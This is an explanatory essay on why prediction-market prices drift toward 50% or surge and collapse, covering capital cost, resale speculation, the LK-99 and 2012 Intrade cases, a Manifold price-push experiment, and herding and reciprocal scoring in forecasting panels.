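For an unlikely event, the range extends much further above the trader's belief than below it, because betting against the event ties up more money. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, identified this asymmetry as a source of bias. Maresca illustrates it with a two-cent error. If a contract worth $0.20 sells for $0.18, buyers can expect a return of 11.1%. If a contract worth $0.18 sells for $0.20, traders must pay $0.80 for "no" and can expect a return of only 2.5%. Traders are therefore quicker to correct a price that is too low than one that is too high. For a likely event the asymmetry reverses, so capital cost pulls prices toward 50% from both sides.

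The price moves toward 50% only if traders disagree about the probability. If everyone believed it was 5%, nobody would trade at prices where the expected profit didn't cover the cost of capital, and the price could be anywhere in that range. When beliefs vary around a central value and cluster near it, a higher capital cost drives away more of the traders on the expensive side, and the price moves toward 50% until purchases and sales balance again. Page and Clemen prove this for small capital costs, and their simulations of markets with 10,000 traders gave the same result for larger ones.

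A steady bias toward 50% can be mistaken for the bust that follows a boom. If the price of an event with a 5% chance stayed at the top of its range, it would fall from 36 cents ten years before resolution to 9 cents one year before, without any new evidence.

The cost of tying up money also limits how high the price of a distant contract should go. At 4% a year, $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so someone who plans to hold a contract that long shouldn't pay more than 68 cents even for a certainty. If a ten-year contract trades at 80 cents, its buyers must expect to resell it, earn interest on it, or have some reason to buy other than profit.

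### The record on Intrade and Kalshi

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an exchange that offered contracts on sports, politics and other events. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, and the data contain more than 500,000 trades. Contracts priced at $0.20 paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts priced at $0.80 paid out 87.4% of the time. This bias toward $0.50 was stronger when more than 100 days remained until resolution, as they predicted.

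Ordinary interest rates are too low to explain a bias of this size. A trader who bought "no" for $0.80 when it had an 84.7% chance of paying out could expect to make 5.9%. The average market lasted 205 days, so even a trader who bought on the first day could expect about 11% a year. The bias also appeared even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that many traders wanted to keep their money free for the next bet. A skilled trader who makes 2% per trade earns a little over 10% in five trades, and gives that up if the money is tied up in a bet on a distant event.

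Political markets are harder to explain. Contracts priced at $0.20 paid out only 10.9% of the time, and those priced at $0.80 paid out 92.8% of the time. These markets lasted only slightly longer than the sports markets (257 days on average, against 236), so capital cost should have been similar in both. Page and Clemen mention attempts to manipulate political prices as a possible reason, but they don't test it.

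Unlikely events are also overpriced when traders have almost no wait for their payout. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange, using only prices from the last ten days before each market closed. At 4% a year, tying up money for ten days costs a trader about 0.1%, but people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average. A small error in the forecast can cause a large percentage loss. If a contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 40% on average, although the price is only two percentage points too high.

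Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the losses with a model in which traders slightly overestimate small chances. In the model, the average trader's belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so an event with a 5% chance looks to that trader like one with a 9% chance. Traders who accepted offers on the screen lost 31% per contract on average, while those who posted the offers lost about 10%.

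Waiting may therefore not explain all of the bias on Intrade. The best evidence that it matters is that the bias grew with the time remaining. Maresca objects that distant events are also more uncertain, which may explain some of the apparent mispricing. But uncertainty alone would not produce the pattern, because traders who know little about an event should give cautious forecasts, and contracts they price at $0.20 should still pay out about 20% of the time.

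### Paying interest on positions

An exchange can reduce the capital cost by paying traders a return on their money while it is tied up. Antweiler proposed that exchanges invest traders' cash in portfolios that match each trader's appetite for risk. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket since September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi's rate was 3.25% and Polymarket's was 4%.

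At that time, no market could have paid interest for two years and then resolved, so Maresca simulated such markets. Each had ten traders, all played by the language model GPT-5.2 and each given $10,000 in imaginary money. Half were told to take high risks and half medium risks. The event's true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw 200 random draws made with that probability. After ten rounds of trading, the traders could invest their remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one.

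The traders were told that the event would resolve in either four days or two years. Over two years, the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one 20% on average. Some markets also paid the safe rate on contracts. There were 100 markets of each kind.

| Result at the end of trading | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
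| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Total trading per market | $135,239 | $120,057 | $157,395 |

The longer wait raised the average error by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Interest had a much larger effect on participation, raising the share of wealth held in contracts from 16.9% to 61.6%.

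The participation result is well supported within the simulation, but the 83% is a rough estimate. The data are consistent with interest reducing the error by anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as the final price, instead of the last trade, the longer wait had no statistically significant effect on the error.

Maresca had expected a bias of about 6 points, based on an extended version of Antweiler's model. These markets aren't enough to support Maresca's conclusion that earlier work may have overstated the problem. The 0.72-point figure measures the size of the errors, not their direction, so it isn't quite the bias that the model describes. The traders also had such good clues that they had little to disagree about. Traders who agree on 5% have no reason to trade between about 5 and 12 cents, so a price near 5 cents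 is compatible with a large capital cost.

Simulated traders also can't show how people behave during a real two-year wait. The wait existed only in the language models' instructions, so they never needed their money back early, and no news arrived that might have started a surge. Maresca left out cautious traders because they rarely bought contracts in trial runs, but they are the people a capital cost is most likely to keep away. In the experiments by Henning and colleagues, language models often produced smaller bubbles than people did, so a calm simulated market is weak evidence that a human one would be calm.

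More participation may not make prices more accurate. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) studied one-day contracts on the exchange TradeSports and found that prices were no more accurate where trading was easier and heavier. Many standing offers came from people willing to buy cheap contracts and sell expensive ones, which could keep long shots overpriced. Page and Clemen likewise found that trading volume had no significant effect on the bias, and the busiest fifth of Kalshi's markets still overpriced long shots. These comparisons don't show what would happen if interest attracted a different kind of trader, but they give little reason to expect that money alone will correct prices.

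Interest also gives limited help to someone who bets against a boom, because the exchanges calculate it on a position's current value. A trader who buys "no" at $0.40 earns interest on 40 cents. If "yes" then climbs from $0.60 to $0.80, "no" falls to $0.20 and the trader's interest halves, while holders of the overpriced "yes" contracts earn more.

### Buying in order to resell

Capital cost explains why patient traders may not correct a wrong price, but not why anyone would push the price up. In 1978, the economists Michael Harrison and David Kreps described how the chance to resell an asset can raise its price, even when traders understand the asset perfectly and disagree only about what the news means.

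Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 30% chance of a certain treaty by 2035. They will interpret a summit next week in opposite ways, after which one will believe the chance is 50% and the other 10%. Each is equally likely to be the optimist. Assume there are many traders like each of them, so a seller can always get the full price the optimists are willing to pay.

If Ana buys a contract today and turns out to be an optimist, it will be worth $0.50 to her. If she turns out to be a pessimist, she can sell it for $0.50 to someone like Ben. The contract will be worth $0.50 to her either way, so she is willing to pay almost that much now. Ben reasons the same way, so the price rises to about $0.50, although everyone in the market believes the contract is worth $0.30. If they had to keep it until 2035, none of them would pay more than $0.30.

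The extra 20 cents depend on traders disagreeing in the future. A contract with ten years to run may have many such summits ahead of it, but by its last day there is no one left to sell it to. The price can therefore fall without bad news if traders stop expecting to disagree about the next piece of news.

### How paired contracts limit the price

In the example, pessimists sell their contracts and leave, but in a prediction market they can also buy "no". Exchanges such as Kalshi create "yes" and "no" contracts in pairs, and the two buyers together put up the $1 that the winner will receive. An offer to buy "yes" for $0.60 is therefore also an offer to sell "no" for $0.40.

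This invalidates the argument for paying $0.50 for "yes". By the same reasoning, "no" should be worth $0.90 today, because next week's pessimists will value it at that. The two contracts would then cost $1.40 together, but a pair costs only $1 to create, so traders could keep creating pairs and selling both halves until the prices added up to about $1. On real exchanges, the sum is rarely exactly $1. In May 2025, "yes" on a Kalshi contract about US inflation cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72 cents, for a total of $1.04.

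After the summit, the price depends on how much money each side is willing to commit. In the model by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. If optimists and pessimists have equal amounts, the contract trades at $0.30, and anyone who paid $0.50 would lose money by selling. The optimists would need three times as much money as the pessimists for a price of $0.40, and seven times as much for $0.45. The price reaches $0.50 only if the pessimists don't trade.

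Betting against a boom also gets cheaper as the price rises. At $0.80, a dollar spent on "no" matches four dollars spent on "yes". Overpricing can last only if buyers keep spending much more than doubters are willing to. In the 1988 laboratory markets, by contrast, doubters could sell only the shares they had.

The interest lost by tying up money can create such an imbalance on a distant contract. Someone who buys "yes" to resell next week gives up less than 0.1% in interest, while someone who buys "no" to hold for ten years gives up 48%. Even a trader who gives the event a 10% chance therefore won't buy "no" to hold until "yes" costs more than 39 cents. Doubters can trade for the short term too, but only if they expect the price to fall soon. People who hear about a surge may also open accounts to join it, while those who find it silly have little reason to trade.

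The data from Intrade and Kalshi don't show which traders meant to resell, so they can't confirm this explanation. If the explanation is right, paying interest on positions should help most where resale is the problem, because it lowers the cost for traders willing to wait. An exchange could test this by paying interest on some of its distant contracts and not on others.

### When only a few people trade

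If the cost of tying up capital keeps most people away, a distant contract may have only a handful of traders, and one enthusiastic buyer can create the imbalance. A small market also has trouble combining what its members know, because a trader with useful information doesn't affect the price if there is nobody to trade with.

In laboratory experiments with small groups, Healy and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Markets*, compared the double auction, in which traders post and accept offers as on most exchanges, with three alternatives. When the information was complex, the double auction did worse than an iterated poll, also known as the Delphi method, in which people give their forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

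A likely reason is that a poll collects an answer from everyone, including people who would not have found a trade worth making. Its members also put up no money and have nothing to resell. The experiment did not test distant events, so it can't show whether people would keep forecasting carefully for years before learning the outcome. But for a complicated question about 2035 with a handful of informed forecasters, the results favour polling them repeatedly over opening a market.

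## Recorded surges and collapses in prediction markets

In late July 2023, a start-up in Seoul claimed to have made a superconductor that works at room temperature and normal pressure. Known superconductors need extreme cold or extreme pressure, so the claim spread around the world within days. Thousands of people bet on whether it was true. Market prices implied a probability of at least 25% at one point, but below 10% by the end of August.

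### LK-99

The material, called LK-99, is a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen. Three exchanges offered contracts related to it, and their questions were not the same:

| Exchange | What "yes" required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | A convincing demonstration that LK-99 is a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure | End of 2024 |
| Polymarket | At least two successful replications by independent researchers | End of 2023 |
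| Kalshi | Peer-reviewed research from outside the LK-99 authors' institutions reporting any material that superconducts above about 23°C | End of 2024 |

Kalshi's contract could pay out even if LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor. According to Manifold's *Room-temp superconductor reported in major journal by end of 2024?*, the Kalshi contract also didn't require a material that superconducts at normal pressure. Polymarket's contract required two replications within five months, so a price of 40% was hardest to justify there.

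Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) had about 6,600 traders, who used play money. Polymarket's *Is the Room-Temp Superconductor real?* (2023) had 1,041, who traded about $5 million.

On 31 July, the blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* that two LK-99 markets already had more than 2,000 traders. A reader commenting on the blog was amazed to see the probability at 25–30%. Also on 31 July, the physicist Sinéad Griffin submitted a calculation that found "flat bands" in LK-99, a feature of its electrons that often accompanies superconductivity. According to the forum post *My current LK99 questions*, prices jumped when someone publicised this as strong evidence, then crashed after others looked at it more closely. Wccftech reported a Polymarket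 price of 26% some time after the calculation appeared. By 4 August, people had wagered more than $1 million on Polymarket, according to *Betting Market Heats Up Over Room-Temperature Superconductor* (Bry, 2023).

By 23 August, laboratories had tried dozens of times to replicate the LK-99 result, and many specialists were confident that the material was not a room-temperature superconductor. University of Illinois (2023) reported that one of its professors, Prashant Jain, had found a confounding effect that helped explain the original measurements. On 28 August, Alexander reported market prices of 5–10%. Manifold's price later fell to 3%, and the contract resolved as "no" on 2 January 2025.

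Accounts disagree about the peak price. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), gives highs in the 40s and says that Polymarket and Kalshi both reached "the 40s to 50s". Austin Chen, who worked on Manifold, wrote that its price stayed well below 40%. Neither gives dated prices. Both could be right if Alexander meant a brief spike and Chen meant the usual level, but this is a guess.

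### Hype or evidence

The writer Erik Hoel blamed hype on social media. In the comments on his essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, someone who appears to be Hoel replied that more trading had made the forecast worse than in an earlier market about a *Nature* paper. If that claim is right, the LK-99 market is a counterexample to the usual defence of prediction markets, that they become accurate once enough people trade.

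Alexander and Chen largely agree with Hoel about the cause. In Chen's account, new traders arriving from Twitter outweighed experienced ones for "a week or so", much as Andrew Yang's online fans had raised his price on the exchange PredictIt during the 2020 primaries. But they think the solution is more betting by informed traders. Those who bought "yes" lost money to the doubters, who will have more to bet next time. Chen made about $2,000, the largest profit on Manifold's main market.

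Alexander offers three pieces of evidence that the price was wrong at the time. He bet against LK-99 himself, the best physicists he knew were very sceptical, and the largest bets on "no" came from people with strong forecasting records, while he recognised nobody comparable among the largest buyers of "yes". His own bet is weak evidence, because somebody would have bet correctly whatever happened. The forecasters' bets are better evidence, since they had built their records on other questions. The physicists' scepticism is harder to weigh. Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical* also found many experts unconvinced, but one of Hoel's commenters pointed out that teams raced to replicate the result because plenty of experts thought it might be real.

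The jump after Griffin's calculation looks most like overreaction. A move from 26% to 45%, for example, is justified only if the evidence is about 2.3 times as likely to appear when the material works as when it doesn't. A specialist in such simulations, replying to *My current LK99 questions*, called the calculation very weak evidence in favour. Many materials that superconduct only near −250°C show the feature the calculation found.

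Chen says that twice as many people bought "yes" as "no". At a price of 40%, "no" buyers put up $3 for every $2 from "yes" buyers, so the average "no" buyer had staked about three times as much as the average "yes" buyer. Their money still wasn't enough to bring the price down quickly.

Manifold also gave every new user 1,000 units of play money. In the laboratory markets of Kirchler and colleagues, new traders and new cash arriving together nearly always caused overpricing. But free money can't be the whole explanation, because Alexander found much the same prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real dollars. The cost of tying up capital doesn't fully explain the prices either, since someone who bought "no" on Polymarket for 60 cents in early August stood to make 67% by the end of the year.

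Some people bet on the market price itself. Polymarket (2023) listed a second contract on whether the average price of its LK-99 contract on 6 August would be between 15 and 65 cents. It drew 77 traders and $201,000 in trading. These traders did not need an opinion about superconductors, because the contract paid them for predicting other traders. They also had a reason to manipulate the main contract's price. Under the rules, the average used prices from a random moment in every ten-minute interval of the day, which would have made manipulation more expensive.

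Prediction markets on LK-99 probably had a real boom and bust, since prices seem to have risen further than the evidence justified. But much of the fall was a reasonable response to failed replications. If a fair price in early August was, say, 15%, the market was perhaps 10 to 30 points too high.

### A trader with seven million dollars

A single trader with enough money can also keep a price too high or too low. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election, in which Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney. The market's 6,300 anonymous accounts made about 287,000 trades over two years. One account, which lost almost $6.9 million, supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney and a third of the money bet on him in the last two weeks.

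This trader traded mainly by leaving very large orders on the exchange. On the afternoon of Election Day, there were orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28–30% and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70–71%. Each contract paid $10 if its candidate won. Before Obama's price could rise above 71%, other traders had to buy everything on offer at that price or below. At 7:30 p.m. this would still have cost them more than $100,000, and they could not send new money to Intrade at short notice.

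Prices on Betfair, a rival exchange, show how the orders affected Intrade's price. Betfair's traders saw the same news, and Obama's price there rose during the evening. His price on Intrade hardly moved while the large trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes. The trader stopped at about nine o'clock, just as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state, and Obama's price on Intrade quickly rose to Betfair's level. When the trader came back an hour later and supported Romney at a lower price, the gap between the two exchanges opened again.

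It isn't certain that this was manipulation. The trader may have thought Romney was underpriced, although Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair, which was harder for Americans to use. Rothschild and Sethi think it unlikely that the bets were insurance against losses on shares. If investors had preferred Romney, share prices should have risen during the first debate, when Obama's price fell from 71% to about 65%, but they did not. It is more plausible that the trader was trying to keep up the morale of Romney's donors and voters, since $7 million is small next to the $2.6 billion spent on that year's election.

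Other traders had a reason to correct the price. For the last few months of the campaign, Obama contracts were 5 to 10 points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair, so buying them on Intrade and selling them on Betfair would have earned traders a nearly safe profit. But traders had to put up money on both exchanges, convert dollars to pounds and pay Betfair 2–5% of any winnings. Also, 87% of the accounts that traded Obama or Romney contracts only ever bet in one direction, so most traders were not looking for errors on both sides. Even so, Intrade's forecasts were about as accurate that year as those of the best poll-based models.

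A similar dispute arose in October 2024, when reports accused a French trader of sharply raising Donald Trump's odds on Polymarket. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, cite a *Wall Street Journal* headline about $30 million of mysterious pro-Trump bets. Polymarket replied that the user was an experienced trader with no bad intent (Fortune, 2024). Trump won, so the bets paid off and no bust followed. One win doesn't show that the higher price was right, and a large buyer may push the price up whether or not he is well informed.

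Fortune also describes evidence of wash trading on Polymarket, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. Heavy trading is therefore an unreliable sign that a price reflects the views of many people.

### Pushing prices at random

In cases like these, nobody knows what the price would have been without the hype or the large trader. Rasooly and Rozzi solved this problem with a field experiment on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. In each market, they randomly chose to buy "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy "no" until it fell by 5 points, or do nothing. The bets contained no information, so if prices tracked the evidence perfectly, the price changes should have been completely reversed.

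Immediately afterwards, prices in the two groups were 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. The gap then closed slowly:

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The 60-day figure is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way, but more than half of the push probably remained. In a racetrack experiment from 1998, Colin Camerer placed large bets on random horses and cancelled them before the race. The effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Races resolve almost at once, and regular bettors have seen many of them, so these bettors may agree more closely on what the odds should be.

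Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a push lasts partly because traders learn from the price. In their model, a trader who sees a price p revises a belief q to

new belief = λ × p + (1 − λ) × q

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the trader gives to the price. If λ is 1, everyone adopts the new price and none of the push disappears. Even with λ at 0, the simulated price recovered by only about 40%, because a few cautious traders with limited money don't fully cancel a stranger's bet.

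Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the push had disappeared after a week in markets with more of each feature and in markets with less.

| Feature | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Trading in the previous day | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| Total trading | 31% | 19% |

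Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, all five differences are in the direction that the model predicts. The advantage of also having the question on Metaculus makes sense if a second forecast lets traders notice that the price is wrong, as Betfair's prices did in 2012. This helps only when the second forecast is independent. During the LK-99 surge, Alexander thought that raw forecasts on Metaculus were similar to everyone else's, once he allowed for its stricter question.

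A smaller follow-up in 110 markets that paid out in dollars gave similar results. Real money may have sped up the recovery, but there were too few markets to tell.

The experiment also tests whether a small rise sets off a larger one. In a laboratory market full of trend-followers, a price that someone pushes up by 5 points keeps climbing, but on Manifold the pushes faded on average. This is good evidence that small, unexplained price changes don't usually start a boom there. It is weaker evidence about surges like LK-99, in which new people arrived with a story to share. The average market in the experiment had 27 traders when the researchers placed their bet.

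The results may not hold for distant events either. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would resolve after 2025, and they note that prices on very distant questions may be easier to move.

### Why prices may react too little at first

Prices in prediction markets can also move too little when news arrives, even if every trader interprets the news correctly.

If traders in the earlier contract on the bill are indifferent to risk, have $100 each, and hold beliefs spread evenly between 0% and 100%, then half of them buy, half sell, and the price is $0.50. Then a committee vote goes well, which is four times as likely if the bill will pass as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 50% should now believe 80%, but the price rises only to $0.67.

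As the price rises, $100 buys fewer "yes" contracts and more "no" contracts. At $0.67, a buyer gets 150 contracts and a seller gets 300, so the market balances only when there are two buyers for every seller. The trader who now thinks the price is exactly right started at 33%. If 80% is the correct probability, the price is still 13 points too low and should tend to keep rising as more evidence comes in, so the chart will show momentum even though nobody is following a trend.

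Sports contracts are useful for studying how prices respond to news, because the news arrives in public at a known moment and the outcome follows within hours. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied Kalshi's contracts on professional basketball games and concluded that prices may adjust gradually when limited attention combines with obstacles to trading. It cites Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page, who found that markets mostly adjusted quickly but briefly underreacted to large shocks.

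There is also some evidence of hype in sports betting. In a study of football betting by Marius Ötting and colleagues, cited in the same paper, people bet more on teams that seemed to be gaining momentum, even when those teams did no better afterwards. More betting on a team doesn't necessarily mean its price is too high, since bookmakers and other bettors can take the other side.

Political prices also often seem too close to 50%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found this bias on Kalshi and a similar pattern on Polymarket. Page and Clemen found the same bias on Intrade.

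In sport, *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) used 23 million trades on Kalshi and found that prices matched the frequency of wins very well in the middle of a contract's life but became less reliable shortly before the end.

These last two studies compare prices with outcomes, and that comparison can't rule out booms. Suppose contracts that have just risen to 40% pay out 30% of the time, and an equal number that have just fallen to 40% pay out 50% of the time. Together they pay out 40% of the time, so the prices look accurate even though traders have overreacted to every move. To find this error, researchers have to sort contracts by their earlier prices.

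### Whether large reversals are typical

People remember the LK-99 market because its price rose on an exciting claim and then collapsed. Cases like it would exist even if prediction markets never made a mistake. Suppose 1,000 questions open at 10%, traders price all of them perfectly, and prices move in small steps. For the 100 events that will happen, the price must pass through 40% on the way up. Since the prices are right, those 100 make up 40% of the contracts that ever reach 40%, so 250 contracts reach it. The other 150 climb from 10% to 40% and then fall to zero.

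Larger jumps would reduce that number, because some prices would skip past 40%. But Manifold alone had well over 2,000 open markets in August 2024, so anyone looking for dramatic collapses will find plenty, and the collapses by themselves don't show that traders were wrong. These collections rarely include surges that ended with the event happening, because nobody calls those surges bubbles.

Evidence that wasn't chosen because of a famous price chart gives little sign that large, unjustified reversals are typical. Random pushes to prices on Manifold faded instead of growing, and the basketball study points to slow adjustment more than overshooting. None of these studies measures how often prices surge and collapse without good reason, and most of the evidence covers short-lived contracts or small price changes. The large reversals that people cite are therefore probably a selected sample,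 although such reversals may still be common among questions that suddenly attract many newcomers.

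## Expert panels that forecast without trading

Members of a forecasting panel have no contract to resell and no money tied up, which removes two of the main causes of mispricing in event contracts. Their combined forecast, often the median, can still rise far above what the evidence supports and then fall back, because panelists read the same reports, see one another's answers and care about their reputations. When a question won't resolve for decades, the organiser may also be able to pay panelists only for agreeing with each other.

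### How a panel moves together

Suppose three panelists each put the chance of a treaty at 30%. They all read the same news report, which is twice as likely to appear if the treaty is coming as if it isn't. Each should move to 46%. But each also sees the other two move up and mistakes this for two more pieces of equally strong evidence, so all three end up at 77%. When they learn that they all relied on one report, they go back to 46%. The panel has had a boom and bust without any trading. A larger panel would do no better, because its members would all make the same mistake, like the trend-followers in the large laboratory markets.

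According to *A normative theory of luck*, people follow a group either because they think the others know more or because they feel uncomfortable going against them. Concern for reputation strengthens the second reason, since an analyst who is wrong along with everyone else has an excuse.

In 2011, Jan Lorenz and three colleagues tested how seeing other people's estimates affects a person's own. They asked 144 people factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and let them answer each question five times. Between answers, some participants saw the group's average, some saw every individual answer, and some saw neither. Among those who saw the average or the individual answers, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the collective error did not shrink.

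Suppose three people guess 20, 40 and 90, for an average of 50. After seeing the average, each moves halfway toward it, to 35, 45 and 70, which leaves the average at 50. If the truth is 50, every individual error has halved, but the group's average is no more accurate. If the truth is 90, the original guesses included it, but the revised ones go no higher than 70, which makes 90 seem impossible.

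This is why studies of social influence can find that individuals' estimates improve but the group's do not. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a scale of 100 after they saw each other's answers. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the danger that members of a group that starts out biased will cluster more tightly around the wrong answer and so appear to agree.

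Influence can also help a group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of influence depends on the combination of how concentrated it is and how the first estimates are distributed. Copying one prominent panelist is therefore a different problem from drifting toward the median.

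### Hiding the group's number

Organisers can delay showing panelists one another's forecasts. Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't anchor the rest. In a 2020 tournament on COVID-19, the organisers gave panelists four days to make their own forecasts before opening the message boards and showing the group's numbers.

Delaying the release of the group's answers seems better than keeping them secret permanently, because the iterated poll that beat a market on complex questions in Healy and colleagues' experiments depends on people seeing those answers. A delay also lets an organiser record what people thought on their own and compare it with their later forecasts. It doesn't prevent errors that come from shared sources, however, because people who read the same report in private still make the same mistake.

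Scoring can also discourage copying. The leaderboards on GJ Open, a public forecasting site, rank people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Someone who copies the crowd's forecast every day therefore gains no advantage over it. Scoring discourages copying only if the question resolves soon enough for a score to matter.

### Paying people to predict each other

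Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked soon, or at all. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with strong track records, splitting them into two independent teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hope that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer will be the natural one to coordinate on.

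Karger and colleagues also explain how the method can fail. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a prize only if all three give the same answer, so they can all win by answering zero.

If Anna and Bob say 100 million, Charlie wins by saying 100 million and loses by saying 500 million, even if he has done the modelling and is sure of the result. The same is true if the other two agree on zero or any other number, because the prize doesn't depend on how many people die.

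The proposed solution is to include someone who always does the modelling. If Anna will say 500 million whatever the others do, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody on the panel is like her, they can win only by doing the modelling too. This assumes that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone who does the modelling expects the others to reach the same answer.

Karger and colleagues say that one such person is enough even among a million forecasters. That is true for the all-or-nothing prize but not for the scheme they recommend, which uses the other team's median. Suppose each team has twelve members, and one says 500 million while eleven say zero. Both medians are zero, so the eleven lazy members of each team have predicted the other team's median perfectly. At least seven of the twelve would have to do the work for the median to reach 500 million.

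A more realistic version of their model assumes that forecasters also care about being right. Each then gives a weighted average:

best answer = (a × own estimate + m × expected answer of the others) / (a + m)

Here a is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and m is how much the prize for matching matters. The fraction m/(a + m) acts as the feedback strength. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, the fraction is 0.9, and someone who believes 30% but expects the others to say 60% should answer 57%. If everyone held these views and saw the results after each round, their answers would close a tenth of the remaining gap to 30% each round. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to encourage research, but a larger prize also weakens this pull toward the truth.

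### Safeguards and tests

Forecasters paid this way have a reason to hold back information that only they have. If a panelist has read an important article in an obscure language, the article helps her predict the other team's forecast only if someone on that team has found it too. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will rarely miss anything. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. For a team of twelve, about the size the researchers used, it is 28%. The person who finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the team's median.

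As other safeguards, organisers can keep team membership anonymous so that friends on opposite sides can't agree on answers, require visible contributions to team discussions, have outside judges rate the reasoning, and use more than two teams.

The first test was a randomised experiment in June 2021, in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes. Another competed to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate forecasters in an earlier tournament. A third group had no reward for accuracy. The errors below are medians, in standard deviations from the unrewarded group's average error, so lower is better.

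| Group | Error in best guesses | Error across the full range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Reward for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as those who predicted the outcome. They did slightly worse when the researchers scored the full range of each forecast (p = 0.03), but clearly better than people who received no reward.

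This is good evidence that ordinary people aim for the truth when they have to predict experts. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that it is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. The superforecasters won prizes based on real outcomes, so the target didn't depend on the participants' answers. In a true reciprocal panel, each team has to predict the other team's answer, which is also a prediction of the first team's answer.

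The second test did use two teams, with 22 experienced forecasters in the final sample. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated US deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change them. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues consider encouraging. But both teams used published models and news stories, which alone could explain the agreement.

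Their forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The scoring method probably didn't cause these errors, since other forecasts for 2020 made at about the same time were similar. The errors show that two careful teams can agree closely and both forecast far too few deaths.

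In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 panelists said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by 15% on average.

Payment for matching did much worse in an experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues, which the same review describes. Participants saw a private clue, reported it and earned money according to how their report compared with another person's. Over many rounds, they learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more. A control group with fixed pay reported more honestly. Coordination was easy because the game had only two possible answers and showed players what every combination would pay. But the experiment confirms that a false shared answer can persist among real people as well as in theory, and that practice can help people find one.

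### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a scheme that makes it less profitable for forecasters to settle on a shared number. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast serves as the outcome, and everyone else earns money for moving the market toward it.

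If a forecaster changes the probability from p to q and the last forecast is r, the payment is

r × log(q/p) + (1 − r) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

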